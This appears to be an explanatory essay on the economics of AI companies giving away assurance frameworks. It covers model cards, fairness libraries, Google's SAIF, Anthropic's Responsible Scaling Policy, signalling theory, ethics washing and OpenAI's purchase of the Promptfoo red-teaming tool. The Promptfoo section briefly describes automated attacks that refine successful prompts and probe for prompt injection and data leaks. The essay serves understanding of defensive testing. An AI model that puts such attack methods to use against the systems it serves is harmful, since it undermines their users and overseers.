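# Why companies give away AI assurance frameworks, and whether they become de facto standards

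## What do companies give away, and what is a de facto standard?

AI assurance means checking an AI system, or the practices of the organisation that makes it, and reporting the results so that others can decide whether to rely on it. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model, for example, usually cannot inspect the model itself, so it relies on what the developer, or an outsider with access, has measured and reported. Companies that build AI give away many of the tools for this work. Google researchers created the best-known template for describing a model, and IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA publish free software for testing one. A few of these releases are so widely used that a newcomer could mistake them for official rules.

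According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance provides "ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". For example, an engineer might measure a speech recogniser's error rate on Scottish accents. Someone then has to evaluate whether that rate is good enough for an emergency call centre and communicate the answer in a form its managers can use. An assurance framework is any reusable method for some part of that job. It can be a form to fill in, a program to run, a list of safeguards to work through or a policy to follow.

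### Who does the checking

The developer (first party), the buyer (second party), or an independent body with no stake in the sale (third party) can check an AI system. These terms come from product testing, where each party may do different things. In the matrix in the Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, a manufacturer may test and inspect its own goods and declare that they conform, but only a third party can certify them.

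Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for all of this. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, follows the international vocabulary in defining it as a demonstration that a product, process, person or organisation fulfils specified requirements. Somebody gathers evidence by testing, inspecting or auditing. Somebody then decides whether the evidence meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. There may be follow-up checks that the statement remains true.

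This procedure assumes that the requirements exist, but for AI they often do not, or not yet. According to the British roadmap, technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what an assurer should check a system against. The department counted 524 companies in the UK assurance market in 2024, worth about £1 billion. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market, and they complained that the companies they were checking would not show them enough. So most of the people in a position to write the missing requirements work for the developers.

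### Four kinds of release

*Documentation templates* tell a developer what to write down. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses, and they presented the work at a conference in January 2019. A model card has nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that may affect performance (such as skin type or lighting), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The central proposal was to report results for each group and for combinations of groups, because an average score hides failures on particular groups. Researchers had found, for example, that commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. Mitchell and colleagues also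 wrote that they aimed to standardise ethical practice and reporting. Developers did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques and could keep the training data section to a minimum. A data card does a similar job for a dataset, and a system card for a whole product built around a model.

*Testing software* produces the numbers that a card reports. IBM released AI Fairness 360 in 2018, a library of code that measures whether a model treats groups of people differently and offers ways to reduce the difference. Microsoft's Fairlearn does much the same. Two other tools are for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. Microsoft's PyRIT automates such attacks on generative AI, and NVIDIA's garak sends hostile prompts to a language model and records which ones work. Whoever writes testing software chooses its metrics, and people who use the code also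 adopt any poor ones, though the software looks more neutral than a template. According to a World Privacy Forum report cited in the British roadmap, as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

*Control lists* name risks and the safeguards, or controls, against them. Google's *Secure AI Framework (SAIF)* (2023) is the leading company example. In Google's (2025) technical guide, the framework divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and locates 15 risks among them, such as an attacker reverse-engineering the model. Each risk has its own controls, such as validating the system's inputs and outputs. A second version adds guidance on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and so can do more damage. Google says it distilled the framework from practices it developed and used itself, which is a reason to take the list seriously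 but also means that a company adopting it adopts Google's view of what can go wrong.

*Published safety policies* differ from the rest because they initially bind only the company that writes them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to tie stronger safeguards to the results. Such documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's competitors, and later legislators, could copy the policy's form.

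The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page lists Fairlearn and PyRIT alongside an impact assessment template, the company's internal Responsible AI Standard, and commercial products such as Purview, which companies buy to manage their data and compliance.

### Degrees of free

A company that releases something for free may permit others to read, use, or change it, or to help decide how it develops. Many releases do not include that last permission.

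Anyone can read the model cards paper, but the copyright notice on its first page allows free copying only for personal or classroom use. Republishing the paper or posting it on a server requires the publisher's permission and may require a fee. This hardly matters in practice, because copyright protects the wording and not the idea, so a developer can write a card under the same nine headings without permission.

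People need a licence before they can safely alter software. LF AI & Data (2026), a foundation under the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI projects, compiled a list of free tools for responsible AI. Each tool had to carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative or the Free Software Foundation recognises, and users had to be able to install it with little or no setup. The list includes AI Fairness 360 and garak, which use the Apache 2.0 licence, and Fairlearn, which uses the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone modify the code and sell the result.

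LF AI & Data goes further and argues that open code keeps a single corporation from dictating what "fairness" or "transparency" means. This is true of private copies, since a bank can rewrite its copy of Fairlearn and define fairness however it likes. But the version that everyone else downloads, and that textbooks and auditors refer to, changes only when the project's maintainers agree. Control over that shared version is what companies give up least often. Google gave up some of it in September 2025, when it donated SAIF data, including the risk map, to an industry coalition that will now update it, as CoSAI announced in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). Anthropic has kept full control of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which other companies may borrow from but only Anthropic can amend.

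Official standards tend to work the other way round. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) charges for copies of most of its standards, but no single company can rewrite them.

### De facto, formal and legal standards

The word "standard" refers to at least three things in this field, and people arguing about company frameworks often switch between them. The National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995), a report for American policymakers, distinguishes them by how they come about.

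A de facto standard emerges from the market when one firm's specifications spread until other firms have to take account of them, as happened with the IBM personal computer after 1981. Usually a sponsor promotes the standard in the hope of profit, but the QWERTY keyboard persists without one. In AI assurance, the term means a method that most people in the field follow although no standards body or law has adopted it.

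A formal standard, under the international definition that Carnahan and Phelps quote, must rest on consensus and have the approval of a recognised body. Consensus here means that manufacturers, customers, officials and other interested parties have had a chance to object. The first formal standard for managing AI within an organisation is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A formal standard need not be compulsory, and the European Union's regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory".

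A government imposes a legal requirement by regulation or by refusing to buy from anyone who does not comply. The National Research Council calls this a mandatory standard and points out that a voluntary standard can easily become one. Governments often write voluntary standards into rules by reference, as American states and cities have done with the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association drafts. A large manufacturer can do something similar by putting a specification into its purchasing terms, which leaves its suppliers with no more choice than they would have under a statute.

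*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the work of governance among several groups. Governments make the laws, and standards organisations write the standards and the procedures for assessing them. Academia and industry build the tools and metrics, while developers and auditors handle certification. AI Fairness 360 fits this scheme reasonably well because it is a tool built by a company. SAIF and model cards fit it badly. Both set out what a careful developer ought to do or disclose, which the scheme assigns to standards organisations, but people at a single company did most of the drafting of each. Neither went through the stage of standard-setting at which outsiders can object.

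It is harder to tell when a company's method has become a de facto standard than when a law has come into force. Formal standards have catalogue numbers, but the National Research Council left de facto standards out of its count of American standards because no institution designates them and because it is largely a matter of judgement whether a product sets the pattern for others or is one of many. As a rough test, a method is only popular if a company can ignore it without consequence, and has become a de facto standard if customers or peers want an explanation from a company that ignores it.

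### From published to required

That test suggests four stages that a release can reach.

A framework is *published* once anyone can get hold of it, which is a low bar. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI that held 939 entries at the end of July 2025. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) found little evidence that any of them was widely used.

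A framework is *used* once people outside the company adopt it for their own work. Model cards have reached this stage. *What's documented in AI* (2024) analyzes 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, which also publishes its own guide to writing them. But people may use a framework only in part. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for programs that write model cards automatically, cites work showing that the sections on evaluation and limitations, which a wary buyer would turn to first, are often missing or incomplete.

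A framework is *expected* once customers, investors or peers ask for it and treat its absence as a bad sign. techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that investors were requiring assurance evidence before investing, insurers were considering it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams were starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade body whose members stand to gain from this demand, so it may overstate what typical buyers do. Asking for evidence also doesn't mean asking for a particular company's framework, since an investor may accept a SAIF checklist, an ISO certificate or a consultant's letter.

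It is *required* once a law or a contract makes it a condition. Model cards reached this stage in the United States through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum of 11 December 2025 from OMB, the White House budget office, which also sets rules for federal purchasing. The memorandum obliges agencies that want to buy a large language model to request "Model, System, and/or Data Cards" from the vendor, along with an acceptable use policy, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. It also directs them to mark the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that a vendor who refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

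OMB's rule keeps the name of the cards Mitchell and colleagues designed but drops much of their original purpose. They wanted performance figures broken down by race, gender and other characteristics, to show whether a model fails some groups more than others. OMB wants the cards as evidence that a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, under an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB says a card often includes a summary of the training process, known risks and benchmark scores, but does not mention results for separate groups of people. It also notes that vendors rarely produce all three types of card, which explains the "and/or".

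A release does not have to pass through the stages in order. A government can require a document that few companies write yet, and a standards body can take up a company's method at any point or never.

Model cards went from a research paper to a condition of federal purchasing in seven years, and Google charged nothing for them. What does a company gain by giving away a framework, and do customers trust it more afterwards? Other industries had free methods long before AI did, and some became standards while others disappeared. It is also unclear how many developers use the free tools for more than show, whether their systems are any safer as a result, and how much changes when a company hands a framework over to a shared body. The political question has the highest stakes. Legislators can use a free framework as a draft for a law, as they have with company safety policies, or decide because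 of it that no law is needed.

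## How does a company gain from giving its method away?

Writing a testing tool or a list of controls takes skilled staff time, and once a company gives the result away, its rivals can use it too. Economists who studied the same problem in older industries identified several ways the company can still gain overall. Most of these apply to AI assurance, though they fit software better than documents.

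### Publishing instead of hiding

Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, call it *free revealing* when an innovator gives every interested party access to its work and charges nobody directly. Publishing a method on a public website counts, and so does spending heavily to get other people to use it, for instance by lobbying for it as a technical standard. Classical innovation theory predicts that firms will avoid free revealing, because anything rivals learn for free should be a loss to the firm that paid for the work.

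Giving a method away can make sense partly because licensing it or keeping it secret is less rewarding than it seems. Surveys reviewed by Harhoff and colleagues found that companies earn little from licensing outside fields such as pharmaceuticals and chemicals, and that the details of a new product or process generally leak out within about a year. Assurance methods are even less suited to secrecy because they exist to convince outsiders, and a customer has little reason to trust a safety test that the developer won't describe.

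When a company publishes its method, other people also improve it and share their improvements, and the company's reputation may rise. Harhoff and colleagues particularly emphasize that a method others adopt can become an informal standard, which discourages anyone from developing a competing version. If the company designed the method around its own circumstances, its advantage can be permanent, because the method suits everyone else less well. Firms therefore have a reason to race to publish first.

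IBM was the first company to make computer chips with copper wiring instead of aluminium, which improved performance a great deal. To use the process at scale it needed new machinery, and equipment makers would build that machinery only if they could sell it to the whole industry. So once IBM was clearly ahead, it told suppliers and rivals more and more about the process while guarding the most sensitive details. Sharing earlier might have let a competitor reach the market first.

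Harhoff and colleagues also modeled the decision to publish. One firm has a method that is worth δ to it if kept secret. If the firm publishes the method, a supplier can improve it and sell the improved version to the firm and its one rival, at a cost of c each. The improved version is worth (1 + µ)δ to the firm that published. The rival gets only a fraction γ of that value, because the method fits it less well. A further parameter, α, measures how far one firm's gain comes out of the other's profit. The supplier improves the method only if both firms will buy the new version.

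The rival buys if γµ > c/δ. The company that wrote the method does better by publishing it if γ < (µ − c/δ) / (α(1 + µ)). In one case that Harhoff and colleagues plot, the supplier doubles the method's value (µ = 1) and adoption costs a quarter of δ, so γ has to be above 0.25 and below 0.375/α. If the two firms compete as hard as the model allows (α = 1), the company gains from publishing only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.375. If competition is half as strong (α = 0.5), the range widens to 0.25–0.75.

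The method has to be general enough for a rival to want it and specific enough to suit the company that wrote it best. The same logic plausibly applies to a control list like Google's SAIF, which grew out of the company's own practices. Consultants and software vendors would take the supplier's role. They wouldn't learn the list if only Google could follow it, but Google would have no edge if it suited every cloud provider equally. However, any value of γ for such a document would be a guess, and the model has only two firms and leaves out reputation.

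### Razors and blades

The model assumes that the author itself uses the method. Many companies that give away testing software have a simpler motive. They sell something else, which economists call a complement, that becomes more valuable when the software is free. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) compares the strategy to giving away the razor to sell more blades. Hewlett-Packard, for example, released some of its own code to help people run the free operating system Linux on its hardware, and expected to earn money from related consulting.

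By their account, releasing code pays if it raises the company's profit on the complement by more than the profit the company could have made by selling the code.

In this invented example, a cloud computing company has written a tool for testing AI models and could make 5 million dollars of profit a year by selling it. The company gives it away instead. The tool works best on the company's own cloud, and 400 organisations become cloud customers because of it, each worth 20,000 dollars of profit a year. Together they bring in 8 million dollars of profit a year, 3 million more than the company would have made by selling the tool.

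The company breaks even on the free tool at 250 customers, but only those who signed up because of the tool should count, which makes the calculation easy to get wrong. If 200 of the 400 would have signed up anyway, the tool brought in only 4 million and the company lost a million by giving it away. An outsider who sees a free tool and a growing cloud business can't tell whether giving the tool away made or lost money, and the company may not know either.

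Giving away a tool that would have earned only 500,000 dollars breaks even at 25 customers. This is why Lerner and Tirole think a company is most tempted to open its code when it is too small to compete in the market for the released product, or is falling behind in it. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, who modelled firms that open some parts of a product and keep others closed, likewise found that low-quality firms are generally more likely to open some of their technology. They also note a drawback, which is that an opened module becomes a free competitor to anything similar the firm still wants to sell. This drawback is probably small for a company that makes its money from cloud computing or access to its models, because assurance tools were never going to be its main business.

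Rivals can collect part of the return. If the free tool runs equally well on every cloud, some of those 400 organisations will go to another provider, which paid nothing for the tool. Lerner and Tirole expect companies to limit their spending on open projects for this reason, unless the beneficiaries organise a consortium to share the cost. A company acting alone can instead protect its return by making the free tool work a little better with its own products than with anyone else's.

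### Why users stay

Attracting users is worth more if they find it hard to leave. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) studies products that are worth more to each user when more people use them. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or it can come through add-ons, since people write more software for a popular computer, or through service, since it is easier to find a mechanic for a common car. An assurance method can benefit in all three ways. Two companies that run the same test can compare results, popular tools attract plug-ins, and an auditor who has seen a report format fifty times will read the next one faster.

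In their model, a buyer is willing to pay a basic amount, r, plus an amount v(y) that depends on how many users the buyer expects the product to have. If two otherwise identical products both find buyers, their prices can differ only by the difference in v(y). So if buyers expect product A to have a larger network, and they value that at 30 dollars, A's seller can charge 30 dollars more. These expectations can be self-fulfilling, because buyers will pay more for a product from a seller they expect to dominate, and it then does dominate. A free tool from a famous company starts with an advantage before anybody has tested it, because people assume that others will use it.

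Katz and Shapiro also asked when firms choose to make their products compatible. Compatible products share one network, so a small firm gains access to a large firm's users. Firms with large networks or good reputations therefore tend to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it does society more harm than good. A company whose testing tool already leads has little commercial reason to make its results easy to move into a competitor's tool.

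The effect grows stronger over time. If a better method appears after most of a field has settled on an older one, the first organisations to switch give up the common method before the new one has many users. They bear most of the burden of the change, so everybody may wait for somebody else to go first, which economists call excess inertia. Users can also rush to the new method and strand those who stay with the old one. A temporary price cut at the right moment can keep a competitor out permanently, and giving a tool away cuts its price to zero.

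Some economists think this literature exaggerates the problem, because ownership and contracts can solve much of it. For example, a vendor with a better tool can offer to pay for a customer's move. That works best when the vendor expects to charge the customer later, and charging is harder when the competing method is free.

### What ties an organisation to an assurance method

Switching costs come from what an organisation has built around a method, while network effects come from the method's other users. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) treat the two together in their survey of lock-in. A bank that has used one company's free testing tool and control list for three years, for example, would probably face switching costs if it moved to another method.

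The bank's risk register probably follows the list's categories, so risks that the list leaves out have no obvious place in it. The bank's managers have learned which score on the tool's fairness metric is acceptable. If the list recommends filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and the company that wrote the list sells such a filter, the filter becomes easier to sell. This can happen without bad faith, because people who write a list from their own experience will naturally describe the problems that their own products handle.

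Engineers will also have connected the tool to the systems they use to build software, so that it runs whenever someone changes a model. They may have learned it before they were hired. Lerner and Tirole note that schools and universities train programmers on open code for free, an "alumni effect" that owners of secret code do not get. A bank that drops the tool has to retrain those engineers or hire others.

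Of the things that tie a customer to a tool, stored evidence is the most specific to assurance. The bank keeps three years of results to show its auditors and regulators that its models are not getting worse, and it could not directly compare them with results from a new tool that scores differently. OpenAI describes this problem in a guide for developers who are moving their tests from its own evaluation product to Promptfoo, a free testing tool. Text-similarity scores may differ between the two systems, and developers may have to rebuild some graders, the components that mark a model's answers. OpenAI advises them to check any rebuilt grader before using it to decide whether a model has got worse. This move is between two products that OpenAI supports, and it comes with instructions, so moving to an unwilling competitor's tool would likely be harder.

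### Promptfoo

Promptfoo shows these forces working together. Its makers gave away a testing tool, sold the parts that organisations need, and then sold the company to OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Ian Webster started the tool on nights and weekends while leading the language model engineering team at Discord, a chat service. He had found that ordinary security scanners could not test for the ways AI products fail. He and Michael D'Angelo launched a company around the tool in 2024 with 5 million dollars from investors, and raised another 18.4 million in July 2025. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, puts the company's reported valuation after the second round at 86 million dollars.

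The tool writes messages designed to make an AI application misbehave, sends them, and uses a model to grade the replies. If an attack succeeds, it refines the attack and tries again. It looks for leaked data and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. It also looks for more ordinary failures, such as a customer service bot promising something the company can't deliver.

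Promptfoo's code carries the same MIT licence as Fairlearn. The business was open core, meaning the basic software is free and customers pay for the functions that organisations need. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists every evaluation feature and every model provider in the free version. Red teaming is free up to 10,000 probes a month, and Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits* defines a probe as a single request to the system under test. A team could therefore run 200 scans of 50 one-message attacks a month without paying, but longer conversations use a probe for each turn. Once a team passes the limit, Promptfoo blocks new scans until the first of the next month. The company says it set the limit because some attacks need a model to write and grade them, and running that model costs money.

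The paid version adds a shared dashboard, single sign-on, permissions for different staff, continuous monitoring and a searchable history of past scans. A lone engineer can do without all of these, but a compliance department that has to prove in November what somebody tested in March needs the scan history. So the company gave away the testing and charged for much of the record-keeping, which also makes it harder for customers to leave.

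On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price and build its technology into Frontier. OpenAI had launched Frontier, a platform for businesses to build and run AI agents, a month earlier. It planned to make automated red teaming a native part of the platform, along with reporting that helps customers document their tests and meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations".

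Testing is a complement of Frontier in Lerner and Tirole's sense. A company that lets an agent into its customer records needs assurance that the agent won't leak them, and it will pay more for a platform that provides it. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by Webster and D'Angelo, reports that more than 350,000 developers had already used the tool. OpenAI was therefore buying a network of users as well as a program, and did not have to persuade anyone to take up a new method.

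Promptfoo's GitHub page now has a notice that the project is part of OpenAI and remains under the MIT licence. By August 2026 OpenAI also had its own product in the same field, OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Red teaming* has a section on the product's enterprise availability and recommends Promptfoo to people who want an open-source tool.

### Can the tester belong to one of the tested?

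Developers use Promptfoo to compare models from competing companies, and one of those companies, OpenAI, now owns it. The Next Web pointed out that Promptfoo's website had listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, and that they had adopted the tool on the premise that it belonged to developers in general. In *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, the investor-research firm Sacra expects the sale to matter little to customers who use only OpenAI's products. Customers who use models from several companies will often prefer a tester with no apparent reason to favour any of them.

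The owner could influence results without falsifying any, because its staff decide which new kinds of attack to add first and how quickly to support a competitor's latest model. *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, a TinyFish company newsletter, adds that the default grader runs on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI has announced no separation between the people who run the open project and those who build Frontier. Having an OpenAI model grade both OpenAI's models and a competitor's is awkward even if the grades are fair.

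The company may also gain data from the tool's users. According to Promptfoo's *Data handling*, the system under test always runs locally or with the user's chosen provider. But if the user has no OpenAI key or ChatGPT login, the tool by default uses Promptfoo's servers to write attacks and grade results, and sends them information that includes a description of the application's purpose. A business that builds on a model from one of OpenAI's competitors may therefore be describing its product to an OpenAI subsidiary.

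Promptfoo's founders and OpenAI have reasonable answers to much of this. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the tool open and continue supporting a diverse range of models. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* still lists Anthropic, Google and Amazon among the supported providers, along with models that run on the user's own machine. Promptfoo's *Grading results* explains that users can replace the default grader with another model, and that those who choose a local model and switch off remote generation can run everything without Promptfoo's servers. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) records an update to the free version on 25 October, seven months after the announcement, and an unchanged limit of 10,000 free probes.

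The licence also offers protection that does not depend on promises. If OpenAI neglected the free tool or skewed it, anyone could copy the code and continue the project separately, which is known as forking. A fork would not have Promptfoo's servers, so it would have to find and pay for its own models to write attacks. It would also need people, and TinyFish points out that Promptfoo's 248 contributors and large corporate users would not necessarily follow it. Lerner and Tirole had noticed the same forces against forking in the 1990s: smaller communities lose economies of scale, other programmers hesitate to support two versions, and a split carries a stigma.

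They also explain why a company's promise to keep a project open is hard to believe. When Netscape opened part of its browser's code in 1998, outside developers made only about two dozen postings in the first year. The code was too tangled for outsiders to work on in pieces, and the licence that Netscape first proposed would have let it use other people's contributions in a private product. Netscape eventually adopted a stricter licence that ruled this out. The MIT licence has no such rule, so OpenAI can legally put its best improvements into Frontier alone.

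The right to fork protects users well against an abrupt change, such as a fee for the basic tool, because everyone would have a reason to leave at the same time. It protects them less well against gradual change. If new attacks reached Frontier six months before the free version, or if support for other companies' models got slightly worse each quarter, no single change might be bad enough to justify a fork. For now this is a worry about incentives, but some of it can be checked against the public record of releases.

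### Microsoft's free tools and its cloud

Microsoft gives away more of each tool than Promptfoo does and earns its money from a separate product. Fairlearn, its fairness library, has no monthly quota or paid edition. Instead, Microsoft sells Azure, the cloud service on which customers can build and run the models that Fairlearn checks. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard, which combines tools for explaining a model's predictions and finding its errors, is open source, but Microsoft also offers it to paying customers inside Azure Machine Learning. The dashboard's launch announcement named Philips, the health technology company, as a user of Azure together with Fairlearn.

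This fits the razor-and-blades account, though the Philips example does not settle which product led to the other. Philips may have chosen Azure for its price and picked up Fairlearn later, in which case giving Fairlearn away did not help Microsoft sell Azure to Philips. The same announcement introduced ten guidelines for product leaders, which Microsoft wrote with Boston Consulting Group. Boston Consulting Group sells advice, so it may gain from free guidelines that companies want help following.

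Microsoft gains less directly from PyRIT, its red-teaming framework. Security teams use it to script their own attacks, so its users are specialists who are unlikely to choose a cloud provider because of it. Agent Security Index recommends PyRIT for scripted attacks over several turns, Promptfoo for routine tests during development, and NVIDIA's garak for broad scans of a model. Microsoft may gain because customers who can test AI systems are more willing to deploy them, and many will deploy them on Azure, but every other cloud company benefits from that willingness too.

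The two business models create different temptations. An open-core company has to decide which functions to withhold from the free version, and each improvement to that version makes the paid one a little harder to sell. Microsoft has no need to hold Fairlearn back, but it is tempted to make the free tools run most smoothly on Azure, which doesn't disadvantage users until they want to move to another platform.

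### When the tie is weak

Lock-in depends on what a user would lose by switching, and with some releases that is very little. A developer who has written model cards under Google's nine headings can rename the headings in an afternoon. The old cards remain readable, no past scores need recalculating, and the developer never needed a Google account. Because anyone can write a card, every company's cards belong to one network in Katz and Shapiro's sense, and Google benefits from the network's growth no more than its competitors do.

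Even testing software can be easy to abandon if users combine several tools. Agent Security Index compares ten open-source red-teaming tools, including Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and one from the Chinese company Tencent. A team that runs garak and PyRIT side by side can drop either with little disruption. Switching is harder when a team relies on a single tool for its test history, dashboards and connections to other systems.

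Control lists are moderately hard to replace. Anyone can rewrite the text, but an organisation that has arranged its risk register, staff training and supplier questionnaires around a list's categories would have to change those too. Even then, the organisation depends mainly on its own paperwork, and the list's author profits only if the categories lead users to something the author sells.

A published safety policy creates the weakest commercial tie of all, because a developer that copies the form of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy buys nothing from Anthropic and can depart from the original at will. Harhoff and colleagues' argument about fit may still apply, since a policy that spreads will suit the company whose tests and procedures it describes. Otherwise, the company can gain only if customers trust it more or lawmakers borrow the policy's terms.

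## Does giving a framework away earn a company trust?

Companies often say they give frameworks away to build trust. Buyers can't see how carefully a developer works, so they rely on its reputation, which makes a good reputation valuable. But giving away a framework should improve a developer's reputation only if a careless company would have found it too expensive to do the same.

The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. If studying is easier for productive people, they will study to a level that isn't worthwhile for everyone else. Employers can then rely on a degree as a sign of productivity, even if the course taught nothing useful. For an AI company, the equivalent of a degree is a public act that is less burdensome for a careful company than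 for a careless one.

### What a careless company would not copy

In an example with invented numbers, a company gains 10 if buyers believe it is careful. A demanding safety policy obliges it to postpone the launch of any model that fails a test, and each delay costs it 2. A careful company fails three tests, so following the policy costs it 6 and leaves it with a net gain of 4. A careless company fails seven, so following the policy would cost it 14 and leave it with a net loss of 4. Only the careful company therefore follows the policy.

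Now suppose each company could instead publish a document about its commitment to safety, at a cost of 1. Either would gain 9 if the document convinced buyers, so both publish. Buyers learn nothing from a document that every company has, so they stop giving credit for it. The companies may keep publishing because a company without a document would look odd.

The demanding policy separates the two companies only while a reputation is worth between 6 and 14. If the market grew and a reputation became worth 16, the careless company would follow the policy too, and buyers could no longer tell the two apart. Buyers would still be better off, since both companies would hold back models that fail tests. Unlike getting the degree in Spence's model, following a safety policy does some good even when it no longer works as a signal.

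A careless company can also publish the demanding policy and ignore it. It spends 1 on the document and gains 10 from the reputation. If exposure costs it 30, cheating is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 30%. So the credibility of a published policy depends on how well outsiders can detect a breach.

### Templates, toolkits and policies

Any company can publish a blank template, however well its own models work, so Google's release of the model card format gave buyers little information about Google's models. A completed card can be more informative, because publishing error rates for each group of people does a developer much more harm if its model works worse for some of them. Developers often leave out the sections on evaluation and limitations. Those with bad results have a reason to, but developers in a hurry would leave the same gaps, and so many cards have them that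 a buyer can't infer much from any single one.

An openly licensed toolkit is mainly evidence of skill, because anyone can read the code and a company without good engineers would struggle to write it. But a developer can build an excellent testing tool and still launch a model that did badly on it.

A policy that can delay a launch comes closest to fitting Spence's argument, because a developer with unsafe models would have to delay more often. But the delays are the signal, and outsiders usually see only the policy. A company that never delays a launch may have safe models or easy tests.

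### Infosys and the advertisement of expertise

Infosys, an Indian company that builds and runs software for other businesses, released its Responsible AI Toolkit as open source in February 2025. The toolkit adds guardrails to an AI model. These are checks meant to catch problems such as leaked personal data, biased answers and invented facts. Infosys mostly sells its staff's time and knowledge, so the toolkit gives potential clients a sample of their work. A bank choosing between consultancies can have its engineers read the code before signing a contract.

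A weaker consultancy would struggle to produce a framework like this, so the release is reasonable evidence that Infosys employs people who understand the subject. It is much weaker evidence about how Infosys behaves on a client's project, where a team that is behind schedule could leave the guardrails out. The signal also fades, because a competitor can install the same code and offer the same features the next day. The competitor can't as easily copy the experience of having written the code, which matters if the client wants changes.

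An outsider can't easily tell whether the toolkit has won Infosys any contracts, because a client may have hired the company first and come across the free tool later. The same problem arises with Philips, Azure and Fairlearn.

### Ethics washing

Critics use the term *ethics washing* for using the language of ethics to look responsible, often to avoid regulation, without changing much else. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) proposes conditions that a company's ethical commitments should meet to be taken seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight, openness about how the company makes decisions, and a stable list of standards that isn't arbitrary. Most free frameworks fail at least one of these conditions. A company that writes its policy alone and can amend it without anyone's agreement lacks outside participation and has nothing to keep its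 standards stable.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a version of the charge against Anthropic. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the company's safety policy focused from the start on possible future catastrophes, at the expense of present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. She called the result a "veneer of safety". Her objection is partly that a company can keep a demanding promise about one kind of risk and gain an undeserved reputation for handling the others.

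Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), agreed that technology companies use ethics to argue for regulating themselves. But she criticised people who dismiss all ethical work in the industry for that reason, because they too need moral reasoning to explain what the companies are doing wrong. Her point applies to software as well, since Fairlearn calculates the same gap in error rates whatever Microsoft's motives were for releasing it. The charge of ethics washing therefore counts more against the reputation a company gains from a tool than against the tool itself.

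The main reply to the charge is that critics can check a company against its public promises. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics could see what it had removed because it had published the earlier version.

This reply is right about the wording of promises but weaker on conduct. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy, but only insiders and invited evaluators can see whether staff ran a test properly. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page describes an anonymous channel for employees to report possible breaches of the policy, which helps if the company acts on the reports. A company that expects to break a promise can also rewrite it first. Critics will then complain that it weakened its policy, but that probably does less damage than being caught in a breach.

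### What anyone has measured

Researchers have hardly measured how customers, recruits or investors respond when a company gives a framework away. Most of the evidence is about companies' general reputation for safety, and much of it is anecdote or opinion.

Expert grades come closest to measuring trust in AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) collects outside reviewers' grades of nine companies. Anthropic came top with a C+ (2.66), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, and no company earned an A in any category. The reviewers used public data and information supplied by the companies, and safety frameworks were one of the six categories they graded. A company that publishes more therefore gives them more to credit and more to criticise. Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected in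 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open models, whose users choose their own safety controls. The grades record reviewers' opinions of companies' practices, and customers may never look at them.

Evidence about recruits is thinner. According to the website The State of AI, researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation. He resigned within the year, saying that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. One case can't show how many others the reputation attracts, but it suggests that people who join a company because of its safety reputation may also leave over safety concerns.

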